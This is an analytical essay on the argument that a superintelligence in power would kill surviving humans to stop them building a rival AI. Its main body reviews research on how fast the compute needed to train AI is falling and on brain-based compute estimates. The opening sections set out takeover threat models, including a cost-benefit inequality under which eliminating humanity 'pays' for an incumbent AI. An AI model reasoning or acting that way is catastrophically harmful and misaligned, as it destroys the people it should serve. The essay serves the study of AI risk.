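# How little hardware, knowledge and stored software would surviving humans need to build a rival AI?

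## What is the rival-AI argument, and what would humans need to build a rival?

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms people at practically everything, including science, business and war. Nobody has built one yet. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and some expect a misaligned superintelligence to take control of the world. They disagree about what would then happen to people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, expects extinction by default and explains why in *The Problem* (2025). In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%.

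The rival-AI argument is one reason to expect that a superintelligence in power would get rid of humans. It holds that surviving humans could build a second superintelligence, which could threaten the first, and that the first would therefore get rid of them. The AI already in power is called the incumbent. A rival AI is one that humans build later and that is capable enough to contest the incumbent's position. How seriously to take the argument depends on how many chips, how much know-how and which stored software humans would need to build a rival, and on how fast those needs are falling.

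### Soares's argument

The usual reference for the rival-AI argument is *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post by MIRI's president, Nate Soares. It addresses only why an AI completely indifferent to people would go out of its way to kill them. Soares describes its points as ones that people had made many times in online comments.

The rival-AI argument is that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and perhaps will if nothing stops them. Humans alone would stand no chance against the first superintelligence, but a second one "could in principle be a problem" for it. The first could design all its infrastructure to withstand whatever humans build next, or it could remove the humans. Soares thinks removing them is easier, and a footnote adds that it is also easier than monitoring them. On this argument, an AI that is indifferent to humans would kill everyone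 as a precaution.

MIRI gives a shorter version, with a condition attached: if the AI has an easy way to eliminate all rivals for good, it will probably take it. That condition deserves some arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that surviving humans build a rival that does the incumbent real damage, *L* the size of the damage, and *c* the cost of removing the humans, including whatever value the incumbent happens to place on keeping them. Removal beats doing nothing when

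*p* × *L* > *c*

and it is the best option only if no other precaution does the same job for less. Suppose a rival would cost the incumbent a hundredth of everything it will ever own, while killing everyone would cost a billionth. Then removal pays as soon as *p* exceeds one in ten million. The figures are invented, but they show how Soares can rest so much on the words "in principle". When the stakes are the whole future and killing is nearly free, a remote possibility is enough. They also show where an opponent can push back, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano did beneath the post by replying that a powerful AI could make the danger from humans negligible at almost no cost.

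Soares calls this outcome overdetermined because he also expects it for other reasons. Living things contain matter and energy that an AI could use. An AI that enclosed the sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth as a side effect. MIRI adds that waste heat and pollution from exponentially growing industry could make the planet uninhabitable within months. These dangers would remain even if the rival-AI argument were completely wrong, because they don't depend on whether humans can build a rival.

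Fear of a rival is worth separating from other motives for killing people because a little goodwill towards humans would affect them differently. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive through an industrial expansion would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it will eventually reach. An AI that cared even very slightly about human survival would accept that loss. The same slight concern probably would not save people whose deaths helped the AI to win or keep power. Greenblatt thinks killing for power matters most for an AI that lacks total dominance, and guesses that, if industry does not cause extinction first, it would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Those guesses include deaths during the takeover as well as afterwards,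 so fear of a rival would account for only some of those deaths.

### What would have to be true of the survivors

Soares is writing about a humanity that has just built a superintelligence and still has its power stations, chip factories and thousands of specialists. People who survived a hostile takeover might have very little of this. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* considers populations in remote and harsh places who escape a nuclear or biological attack. It grants that an AI might not bother to hunt them down, because they would pose no threat unless they started to rebuild civilisation, but it expects the side effects of the AI's industry to kill them anyway. Survivors could be anyone from the residents of an Arctic fishing village to the full staff of an AI company, and the rival-AI argument is much stronger for the company's staff than for the villagers.

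For a given group to be a threat of the kind Soares has in mind, four things must hold:

1. The group has the hardware or can make it: working AI chips, and the electricity and cooling to run them.
2. It has the knowledge, meaning people or documents that explain how to train an AI and the data to train it on, or else it has stored models that spare it some of the work.
3. It can finish before the incumbent notices and intervenes.
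4. The result is strong enough to matter against an incumbent that has spent the intervening time growing.

There is evidence on each of these, though much more on some than on others. Their probabilities multiply, so if each had one chance in ten, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. That is still a thousand times the threshold of one in ten million in the example above. Defeating the argument therefore requires showing either that a rebuilding project would almost certainly fail, rather than just probably, or that the incumbent has an easier way to make it fail.

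Meeting one of the four conditions can also make another harder to meet. A large stock of chips shortens the work, but it uses a lot of power, gives off a lot of heat and is hard to hide. A few machines in a cellar are easier to hide but may need many years, during which parts break and the incumbent gets stronger. Better methods ease both problems because they reduce the computing required.

### The computing terms

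Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are formulas containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random, and the network is useless until training sets them. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky gives a simplified description of training in which the system tries something, receives a signal about how well it did, adjusts itself, and repeats this until it is good at the task. Nobody writes the resulting skills in by hand. MIRI says that developers grow such systems rather than design them, and points out that engineers have released more capable models year after year without being able to explain why a model makes a particular choice.

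To build a rival AI, survivors would need a recipe that works, a great deal of data, and the means to do a huge amount of arithmetic, but not a theory of intelligence, which nobody has.

Running the finished model is called inference. Training is like the years of practice and studio sessions behind an album, the weights are like the resulting music file, and inference is like playing it. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and copying the weights costs almost nothing, but having a copy does not give anyone the ability to train a better model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer lets anyone download and keep.

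A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOPs. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations hardware performs per second. People often confuse the two, but they differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one operation per second without sleeping, they would need about a day and a half to match one second of an H100's work at that speed.

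A rule of thumb connects these quantities. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word, in the training text. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token that the model reads or writes. Take a model with 100 billion weights and a training text of 10 trillion tokens:

training: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

an answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP

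A single H100 at top speed would need about 190 years for the training and a fifth of a second for the answer. Real chips run well below top speed, and a model of this size would need several H100s just to hold its weights in memory. But the training still takes about thirty billion times as much computation as the answer, and such engineering details don't close that gap, so a group that can run a model may be far from able to train one.

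The H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series are other examples, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that such chips exist because most of the work in training and inference splits into pieces that hardware can do at the same time. An accelerator does each piece more slowly than an ordinary processor would, but it does thousands at once, so it finishes this kind of work much sooner.

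Since chips differ in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch compares speeds on 8-bit numbers rather than 16-bit ones, which in most cases makes little difference to the ratio. One weakness, which Epoch acknowledges, is that the unit relies on paper specifications, and chips in use can fall short of them. The unit also ignores how the chips are connected. A thousand accelerators wired together in one hall have the same rating as a thousand scattered over a continent, though the connected ones are far more useful for training a large model.

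The hardware needed to build a rival AI also depends on software, because the computation required for a given ability is not fixed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the term algorithmic progress for improvements in algorithms, data and training techniques that let a model reach the same capability with less computation. The rate of this progress is usually expressed as a halving time, the period in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. Ten halvings cut the requirement roughly a thousandfold, so a project that once needed a thousand chips would need about one.

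The compute floor is the smallest amount of computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability with the best methods known at the time. The amount developers actually use is only an upper limit on the floor, since a company in a hurry may use ten times what it needs. The floor falls as people discover better methods, and it would rise again if the survivors had lost them.

### Running a model, matching the best, surpassing everyone

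"Building an AI" can mean three different projects, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another. A desktop computer that can run a capable model could not necessarily train a superintelligence, and the enormous size of today's data centres does not prove that a superintelligence will always need one.

Running an existing model is by far the easiest option. The group needs a copy of the weights, a short program, electricity and enough chips to hold the model, which can mean a single server. It doesn't have to train anything, but it gets only the abilities the model already had, and similar models failed to prevent the takeover even when they ran on whole data centres. A stolen copy of the incumbent would be capable enough, but it would presumably share the incumbent's goals and so make a poor rival. A stored model could more plausibly be used to write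 code and do research for a harder project.

Training a model equal to today's best is much more demanding, but people have done it, so a method exists and the order of magnitude of the resources required is known. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. Survivors who wanted to match it from scratch would need chips, data and a good deal of know-how that OpenAI has never published. They would probably also need computing for more than the training run itself, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* lists research as a separate use of developers' chips, alongside training and inference. A superintelligence would, by definition, outclass the resulting model. The model could count as a rival only if the incumbent were not much stronger than the AI of 2026, or if the model could help its owners build something better.

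Soares's argument concerns the remaining project, training a superintelligence, and nobody knows how little compute that would take. Nobody has completed such a training run, so we don't have even an upper limit. In the argument's scenario, the incumbent's own training run would be only a rough guide. A first success seldom uses the least compute possible, and the incumbent might have improved itself afterwards by methods that no human has seen. The incumbent would very likely have a better idea of the minimum than the survivors did.

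Not knowing the minimum training compute matters because the possible range is so wide. If the minimum were 10^22 FLOP, one H100 at top speed could do the training in about four months, and any cellar with a power supply would be a possible site. If it were 10^28 FLOP, training in the same four months would take a million H100s working together and enough electricity to run them.

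## How fast is the computing needed to train a given AI falling?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Better methods could eventually bring a millionfold reduction, cutting a training run from 10^28 FLOP on a million H100s to 10^22 FLOP on one. That would take about twelve and a half years at the slowest of these rates and less than three and a half at the fastest. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, warns that continued progress could eventually make a single consumer graphics card enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

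The two ends of that range describe different things, and neither describes a group working with a handful of chips. Nearly all the evidence comes from an industry with thousands of researchers whose training runs get bigger every year, and some of the measured progress depends on the runs getting bigger.

### What researchers measure

To measure progress in methods, researchers take an old method and a new one and ask how much less computation the new one needs for the same result. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^19, the gain is 4. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function *f* of the computation *C* that goes into the old method:

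new method with *C* / *f*(*C*) FLOP = same performance as old method with *C* FLOP

Most earlier estimates treated *f* as a constant, so an improvement that saves a factor of 4 in a small run also saves a factor of 4 in an enormous one. A single yearly rate can then describe the whole field. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, for instance, the computing needed halves about every seven and a half months. But if *f* grows with *C*, a yearly rate means little unless the size of the run is also given.

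"The same result" can also mean either the same loss, which is a model's error in predicting the next token of a text, or the same score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. A company can raise a benchmark score by choosing training text that resembles the questions, so rates of decline based on benchmarks tend to be higher.

### From 3 times a year to 60

The standard estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell roughly threefold each year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months. At the central rate, the required computation falls by a factor of about 22,000 over nine years. The estimate is based on published results for 231 language models from 2012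 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as it gets more weights and more training text, and they measured algorithmic progress as the yearly gain in how much each weight and each token counts.

Ho and colleagues themselves doubted that total. Their data showed no saving as large as 10,000 times. They suspected that recent inventions might help little or not at all in much smaller training runs. They also wrote that they had no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones by using the full set of modern methods, which is what survivors would be hoping for.

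The estimate also covers only pretraining, the long main phase in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, the later phases that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem-solver. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to cover newer models by placing 179 of them on one capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. It estimated how much of the improvement in the best models came from extra computation and attributed the rest to better methods, which implied that the computing needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year. That figure depends heavily on how much extra computation improves capability, which could be estimated only from three families of Meta's Llama models. Two of the families imply a 4- or 5-fold fall a year, and the third implies a 20-fold fall. The data were too limited to test whether the rate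 differs between small and large training runs.

The figure of 60 comes from a simpler method, used in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). For each of a series of scores on an index of benchmark results, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gives more weight to the better-supported lines falls by a factor of about 60. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months after the older, took about an eleventh of the training computation and did better on the tests. Scher's overall guess for the coming year was a factor of 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

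Each of those lines rests on a few models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. Epoch AI notes that at one of the scores the method gives an implausible 30,000-fold fall per year. If the first model to reach a score used far more computing than it needed, later models will make the fall look faster than it was.

Critics raised other problems, all of which suggest that the true rate is lower. Newer models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks themselves, and test questions leak into training text over time. Many newer models also "reason", writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This raises scores by using more computation at inference, which Scher's method doesn't include. Scher regards reasoning as real progress because the absolute cost of running a model is usually small. That is fair for a company with a data centre, but survivors would have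 to train and run the AI on the same few chips, so slower inference would offset some of the saving in training. Even so, 3 times a year looks too low for this kind of progress, and one of the critics said so too.

In its 2026 review of all these estimates, Epoch AI settles on a roughly 10-fold fall each year in the computing needed, including gains from post-training, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The reviewer, Anson Ho, who is also the first author of the two statistical papers above, admits that the figure might change from day to day. Ho also finds it puzzling. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. The two main candidates for explaining the gap are the growing size of training runs and better data.

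### Gains that only large runs collect

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They took a small modern language model and swapped one component at a time for an older version, such as the formula inside each artificial neuron, the way the model keeps track of word order, or the procedure that adjusts the weights. Then they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with a good design from before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, which is too high because the improvements overlap.

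They could not test some changes, so they took estimates from other research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each token; about 3 for better data; and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Including these brings the total for small runs to about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They found most of it by changing the size of the training runs. They trained a series of Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, and a series of LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In both series the loss fell smoothly as computation rose, but it fell faster for the Transformers. A Transformer with modern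 components improved at almost the same pace as one with the components of 2017, so those later refinements reduce the computation needed by about the same factor at any size.

The published fits make it possible to see what this does to a small run. Above an unavoidable minimum, the loss is 86.2 × *C*^−0.093 for the Transformer and 39.7 × *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two equal gives a saving of roughly *C*^0.28 / 4,200, which nearly doubles each time the LSTM run gets ten times bigger:

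| LSTM run (FLOP) | Saving from the Transformer | Transformer run that matches it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 times | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 10^18 | 26 times | 3.9 × 10^16 |
| 10^20 | 93 times | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| 10^22 | 340 times | 3.0 × 10^19 |

The same invention makes a training run of 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP equivalent to an LSTM run seven times as large, and a run of 3 × 10^19 FLOP equivalent to an LSTM run 340 times as large. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the experiments, so they are more useful as illustrations of the pattern than as measurements.

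The other change whose benefit depends on the size of the training run is in how developers divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. Until 2022, many followed OpenAI's advice, which favoured bigger models. DeepMind then showed with its Chinchilla model that model size and the amount of training text should grow in proportion. Following the older advice wastes little computing in small runs but a lot in large ones.

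Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to Transformers cuts the computing needed by a factor of 352, dividing the budget better cuts it by 3.7, and everything else they counted cuts it by 2.6. Together these give a factor of about 3,360, which is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, used here because the factors multiply.

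These totals are uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and that scale dependence might itself change over that range. The final experiments took three days on eight older graphics chips. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, changing the gap between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to about 36,000, and another version of the test gives a far wider range. In every version, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress.

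Later work also finds savings that grow with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts designs reduce the computing needed by a factor well above 2, and by more in larger runs. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports new changes to the Transformer whose savings also grow with scale. One reduces the computing needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and by more above that.

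Scale dependence also explains how an industry can appear to make steady progress while inventing little. The training computation of the leading language models has been growing about 5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If each year's runs are bigger, a scale-dependent invention from 2017 saves more each year, and a statistician who assumes a constant saving will record the difference as new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues give the extreme case of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all built by the same method. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which their advantage stays at a factor of 2.

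Projecting these results to 2025, Forethought estimates a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency since 2017 with training runs growing as they did, but only a 155-fold gain if every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The smaller gain still means that efficiency doubled about every 13 months, but almost all of it comes from the Transformer. Survivors would already know about the Transformer, so they could not get that gain again.

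### How much comes from better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that what people call algorithmic progress is mostly better training data, and Epoch AI finds much of the case convincing. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter and rewrite the text, pay experts to write more, and have AI models generate the rest. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is particularly effective. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training computation.

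Distillation looks more efficient than it is because the reported computation usually includes training the small model but not the teacher model it learns from. This hardly matters if the teacher already exists, but it matters a great deal to anyone who would have to build one first. Survivors could use distillation only if they had a stored model worth learning from.

The most direct comparison of gains from better data and better training recipes is in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained new models on combinations of published recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Over those six years, better recipes cut the computing needed by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the whole period, well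 below the 44 times expected from multiplying the two factors.

A rate of 1.57 is about half the standard estimate of 3, and Patel and Han offer several reasons for the gap. Their runs were too small to benefit from gains that depend on scale, they had to choose one recipe and one collection to represent each year, and they scored the models on fairly easy questions, most of them multiple choice. Small runs are, however, a better guide to survivors' prospects than giant ones.

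Better data may also favour a small group. Patel and Han suggest that low-quality text harms small models, which have little capacity, while large models can absorb a lot of it without harm. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training text helped at low levels of computation but became counterproductive at high ones. People can also keep a cleaned collection of text on a disk, whereas an engineer's experience is lost when the engineer dies. But data won't keep improving at the old pace. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much better selection can improve a fixed archive.

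Steven Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, estimates similarly modest progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Byrnes divides the progress into five parts. The first is improvements to the core learning method, which, excluding the Transformer itself, have probably raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. The second is techniques for handling long documents, which are important but hard to express as a saving. The third is tuning software to particular chips, which has a limit because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. The fourth is better data. The fifth is changes such as training on human feedback and long reasoning, which gave models new abilities rather than reducing the computing they need.

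Tuning may explain why people inside the companies quote higher rates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, buys many more, and finds that the larger cluster is only 40% busy because the chips wait for one another. If its engineers tune the cluster back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold gain, although they have only restored the old level. Anyone who also counts the new chips has then counted the same improvement twice.

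Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2, as a check. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less after seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, tuning for 2.5, better learning methods for 5 and better data for 8. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and together they cut it by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 per year. The split is guesswork, but nanochat is a small training run, taking three hours on eight H100s, and the resulting rate is close to what Patel and Han measured.

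### Catching up and going further

The first company to reach a new ability is usually in a hurry and uses as much computing as it takes. Other developers then reach the same ability with less. Scher measured how fast the computing needed falls, and called this catch-up progress. Reaching an ability that no model has yet had is harder, and better methods have helped much less with that.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of exam-style questions. The least computation used to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when minor developers are included. But the training computation of the best models grew by a factor of almost 5,000, and computation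 explains 80 to 90% of their performance. Improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computation over the same period.

The 8,000-fold fall tracks the most efficient model that anyone produced in hundreds of attempts. Mertens and colleagues also found that a single company can train two models whose efficiency differs by a factor of more than 40. A group with the time and electricity for only one or two attempts shouldn't expect to match the record, and even average efficiency would be a good result.

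*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also separates efficiency at fixed tasks from new capability. The efficiency estimates it pools include one from image recognition, where the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved about every nine months. That is close to the standard rate for language models, but both rates are for tasks that some model could already do.

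Survivors who wanted to match the best AI of 2026 would be catching up, and they could use any stored models as teachers. Building a rival capable of threatening a superintelligence would also be catching up for people who had helped to build that superintelligence and still had their records, since they could try to repeat its training run with less computation. Everyone else would know only that such a system is possible. They couldn't read its training recipe or learn from its outputs, so they would face the harder task of developing new capabilities themselves, where most progress so far has come from more computation.

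### What carries over to a group with few chips

Survivors would start with whatever existing methods they could remember or look up, and the compute floor already accounts for those methods. Reducing today's requirement by another factor of 22,000 would mean assuming that someone makes another advance equivalent to the Transformer. Further progress would have to come from the survivors' own research, and whether a small team could do that research is a separate question.

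For training runs that stay small, the best-supported estimate is that the computing needed falls by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 a year. At 1.57, a millionfold reduction would take about 31 years. That was the pace of a whole field publishing its results, so a few dozen people working alone would probably be slower. The rates of 16 to 60 times a year fit only a group that is following others, with stronger models to copy and many competitors looking for shortcuts. They would apply to survivors in hiding only if the AI industry were still running.

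At top speed, one H100 can perform 10^19 FLOP, the size of the largest runs in Patel and Han's study, in less than three hours. A hundred H100s running at that speed for a year would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than two hundred times the level at which Gundlach and colleagues put the savings in the thousands. A group with a hundred working accelerators would therefore get most of the scale-dependent gains that the industry had made by 2023, missing only those that take effect at the scale of the very latest runs. Someone with one old gaming card would miss far more. There is very little controlled evidence for runs larger than Patel and Han's experiments but smaller than the largest commercial ones, and a rate anywhere from 1.5 to 3 times a year would be defensible in that range.

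Post-training could move the answer in either direction. Patel and Han think that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, but they leave it out of their figures. If reinforcement learning works well on modest hardware, a rate of 1.5 to 3 times a year is too low. Forethought suspects that it doesn't, because a weak model rarely succeeds at hard tasks and so has little to learn from, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

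Researchers also had little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs while computing was growing fivefold each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit on computing, they might develop methods that make ever better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record how much these methods would improve, because nobody with the industry's resources has had to look for them.

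## How little computing could human-level AI need in principle?

The human brain is the main evidence for how far the computing needed for AI could fall, since measurements of past progress show only how fast it has fallen so far. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so in 32 years it uses roughly 5,600 kilowatt-hours, about half the electricity an average American home uses in a year. With that much energy, people learn a language and a trade, and some learn enough mathematics to advance the field.

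If a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does, then, given the right program, human-level AI needs no more computing than a brain does. It could need less. Natural selection hardly favoured skill at algebra or programming, so a machine built for such work might need less computing than a brain does.

### How much computing a brain does

Neurons communicate by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes, across synapses, the junctions between one neuron and the next. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how many spikes cross synapses each second and how much arithmetic would do the job of each crossing:

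10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 crossings per second

10^13 to 10^15 crossings per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, so Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts, also tried other methods. One is to take the computing that existing software needs to do roughly what one part of the brain does, such as the retina, and scale it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this less weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. Another method uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many FLOPs a second.

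Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s, about the top speed of a single H100, is more likely than not to be enough for human-level AI. He puts the chance that it needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Neuroscientists have no consensus on how much is needed, and Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), argues for a lower figure of at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and calls this a "very conservative upper bound". Byrnes thinks the evidence favours 10^14 synapses and a rate nearer 0.1 spikes per second, and allows one operation each time a spike crosses a synapse, because much of what a synapse contributes may be simple logic.

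Byrnes calls the figure of 10^14 conservative because copying the brain's wiring is a wasteful way to get the brain's results. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or much more slowly by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Similarly, imitating a 1990 Super Nintendo perfectly took a PC with a clock a thousand times faster than the console's, but PCs only about eight times faster had long been running less exact imitations that played the same games. Byrnes guesses that programming the brain's methods directly would save a factor of about 100 over simulating neurons, and admits to giving no justification for it. The calculation of 10^14 doesn't use that factor, but calling the result conservative depends on it. If each crossing needed 100 operations, Byrnes's count would come to 10^16.

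Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one PC with such a card could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate applies about three years after the method for building such an AI becomes widely known, so it assumes that the hardest part, finding the method, is already done. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, equivalent to 300 Nvidia H100 chips. Byrnes suspects that these forecasters were picturing a bigger version of existing language models.

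An example from Paul Christiano, quoted by Byrnes, suggests that some intellectual work might need less computing than a human brain provides. A network with fewer than 50 million weights can play chess far better than any person, though even a honeybee has about a billion synapses. People plainly make better use of their brains in science than in chess, but Christiano thinks nobody knows how much better.

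### One lifetime of learning

A brain also has to learn, and the computing it does while growing up is a rough counterpart to a training run. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Byrnes's rate

10^14 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^23 FLOP

and at Carlsmith's central rate the total is 10^24. One H100 at top speed would perform 10^23 FLOP in a little over three years. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26, or 5,000 times as much. Newer models may have taken more, since their developers rarely publish the figure.

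Companies passed 10^23 operations years ago. DeepMind used about that many in 2019 for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, and OpenAI used about as many for GPT-3 in 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). GPT-3 was trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. If the lifetime figure is right, GPT-3's makers had enough computing but lacked a method that learns as much from experience as a brain does.

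Such a method would also need much less computing for training, relative to running, than language models do. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computing as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky has put the corresponding ratio for language models at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. One suggestion is that a brain as large as ours would ideally learn for millions of years, but animals die too soon. If a gaming PC can run a brain-like AI and the ratio is 20, a few dozen such machines could in principle do a lifetime's learning in about a year, provided that they can share the work.

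Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computing it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train an AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The lifetime calculation is one of six possible starting points, or anchors, for this different question. Cotra multiplies its 10^24 FLOP by about 1,000, for two reasons. AI systems had needed far more experience than people do (AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes), and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. Cotra calls the size of the factor somewhat arbitrary. Cotra then gives less weight to amounts of computing that companies could easily have tried already, which raises the median to 10^28 FLOP.

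Cotra also points out that human products tend to cost more to make than their natural counterparts. In a comment shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objects that such comparisons don't depend on how good AI methods are. He argues that comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves, would have given much the same penalty for human-made products 20 years earlier or later.

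At the other extreme is the evolution anchor, which adds up the work of every nervous system since the first neurons appeared. Cotra takes a tiny worm as the typical ancestor:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP

The other anchors lie between these two. Three of them are estimates of how much training a network about the size of the brain would need if existing trends hold. That amount depends on how long it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The anchors' weights are from Epoch AI's summary.

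| Anchor | What it assumes | Median (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human upbringing, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after up to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% |
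| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

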